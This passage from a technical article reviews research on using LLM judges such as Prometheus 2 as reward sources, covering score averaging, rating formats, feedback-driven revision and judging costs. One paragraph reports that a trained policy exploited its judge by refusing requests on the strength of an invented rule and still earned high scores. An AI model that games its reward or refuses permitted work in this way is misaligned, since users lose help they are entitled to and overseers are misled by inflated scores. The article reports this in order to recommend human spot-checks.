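| 3 | 3.2 | −2 | −1.74 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2 | 1.74 |

Now no pair is tied, so every response contributes to the update. Those contributions are accurate only if the small differences in probability reflect differences in quality.

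Ji and colleagues also train the evaluator to make these averages meaningful. Their experts gave fractional scores such as 3.8. Ordinary imitation would round that to 4 and push all the probability towards 4, so they add a second loss, the squared difference between the weighted average and the expert's score. The evaluator still writes a critique and a whole number, but the second loss trains it to leave some probability on 3.

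Without such training, writing feedback first can remove most of the benefit. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 score each RewardBench response from 1 to 9. They measured how often the better response in each pair got the higher score, counting a tie as half right.

| Prometheus 2 output | Most likely score | Weighted average |
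|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then score | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Score only | 66.0% | 75.2% |

This fits the earlier concern that feedback leaves nearly all the probability on one score. Without an explanation, the probabilities stay spread out, and their average breaks ties usefully. A user who needs only a reward from Prometheus 2 might therefore do better to skip the feedback. This doesn't apply to comparisons. When Wang and colleagues used Prometheus 2's probabilities to choose between two responses, accuracy fell from 69.7% with an explanation to 48.8% without one, which is about chance. They used their own prompts and scale, so anyone using the normal Prometheus format should repeat the test.

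### Ratings or true/false verdicts

The evaluator can also give finer verdicts directly. Zhang and colleagues, who found that the order of feedback and verdict mattered mainly for a weak judge, also compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They trained the same two small policies with the same two judges and tested them on the same four question sets. The table averages each judge's eight results.

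| Judge | True/false | Rating from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.363 |

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with the weaker judge. They also led to fewer tied pairs in all eight training settings and, in seven of them, fewer groups in which every response had the same reward.

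GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings where it was the judge, so training on the ratings probably produced better policies because they had fewer ties. A slightly less accurate judge can produce a better policy if it separates more responses. The weaker judge's ratings also broke ties, but many of the differences they introduced may have been noise.

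### A distilled judge in the training loop

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the Prometheus approach as a source of rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the reasoning and the 0-to-9 scores of a teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained them with reinforcement learning on those scores. They used the trained Qwen3 models' probability-weighted scores as rewards for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

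Policies can learn to exploit such a judge. In this experiment, one policy learned to refuse requests by citing an invented rule, and both the student judge and its teacher gave these refusals high scores. The teacher's scores alone are not enough to check the result of training, so people need to read a sample of the policy's responses. A judge from an unrelated model family can serve as an extra check.

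### Using the feedback to revise answers

A reward uses only the score, but the feedback could also help a policy improve its answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had a judge score and critique a response, then gave both to the policy and asked for a revision. After up to nine revisions, the judge picked the best version. They divided the result by that of the better of two simpler methods, taking the greedy response or choosing among ten ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 would mean that revision beat both.

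No judge reached 1. Prometheus 2 got 0.976 with 7 billion parameters and 0.966 in the 8x7B version, the three SFR-Judge models got 0.941 to 0.951, and Themis, an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, got 0.996. A figure below 1 doesn't mean that the feedback usually made answers worse. Revision sometimes beat one of the simpler methods but never clearly beat both on any dataset.

The researchers read more than 100 revisions to see what went wrong. Judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow, so their feedback did not prompt the policy to correct them. Judges also criticized minor style issues in correct answers, and the policy sometimes replaced those answers with wrong ones. The smaller Prometheus 2 prompted more revisions than the other judges, but the results were no better. When a policy revised a lot, the judge most often chose the original response.

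Zhang and colleagues had more success with a single revision. The judge read the response and the question's rubric, then picked one to three weaknesses from a fixed list of eight. In a separate call, without seeing the rubric, it turned these weaknesses into specific advice. The revised responses scored higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100.

Their judges were newer and more capable than Prometheus 2, and the rubric helped them find the weaknesses that the final grader would mark down. The revisions also had to beat only the original answer, which is easier than beating the best of ten. A user with a strong judge and a good rubric has reason to try one round of revision. With Prometheus 2, the results so far give no reason to revise a response instead of choosing among several, at least for mathematics, code and precise instructions. People might still find Prometheus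 2's feedback useful when they revise their own work, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What the judgments cost

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of judgments in a typical reinforcement learning run. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt and went through the data five times, so each prompt needed 80 calls to the judge. That came to about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts. Each call covered the whole rubric, and judging each criterion separately would multiply these totals by the number of criteria.

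A million calls would have cost more than $120,000 at Kim and colleagues' 2023 estimate, but they cost about $350 at the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier. Price is no longer a serious obstacle to using a cheap API judge, though training still has to wait for its verdicts.

Judging all the criteria in one call saves money but weakens the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons and more ties in seven of eight settings. The average score fell from 0.341 to 0.329 with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, but only from 0.352 to 0.348 with GPT-OSS-20B, so the saving is easier to justify with a strong judge.

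An open judge has no fee per call but needs its own hardware. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on 32 A100 GPUs and ran the judge on another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so judging alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Most of the judge's computation went into writing its reasoning, and Liu and colleagues varied the length of that reasoning for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning per judgment | Agreement with the teacher (alpha × 100) |
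|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Raising effort from medium to high used almost five times as many tokens and increased agreement by 3.3 points. With pairwise comparison, each response's reward was the share of the other seven responses in its group that it beat, and training took roughly six times as long as with single scores.

If a good rubric already exists, a builder may not need a judge during training. Rezaei and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy, which raised that copy's scores by 31 to 46 points. The policy then wrote one response per prompt without seeing the rubric, and training moved its probability for each token towards the frozen copy's. Across four models, this improved medical scores by 6.1 points on average, compared with 5.9 for reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On science,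 the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points respectively. Reinforcement learning did better in some settings when the judge was stronger, so a good enough judge can still be worth using.
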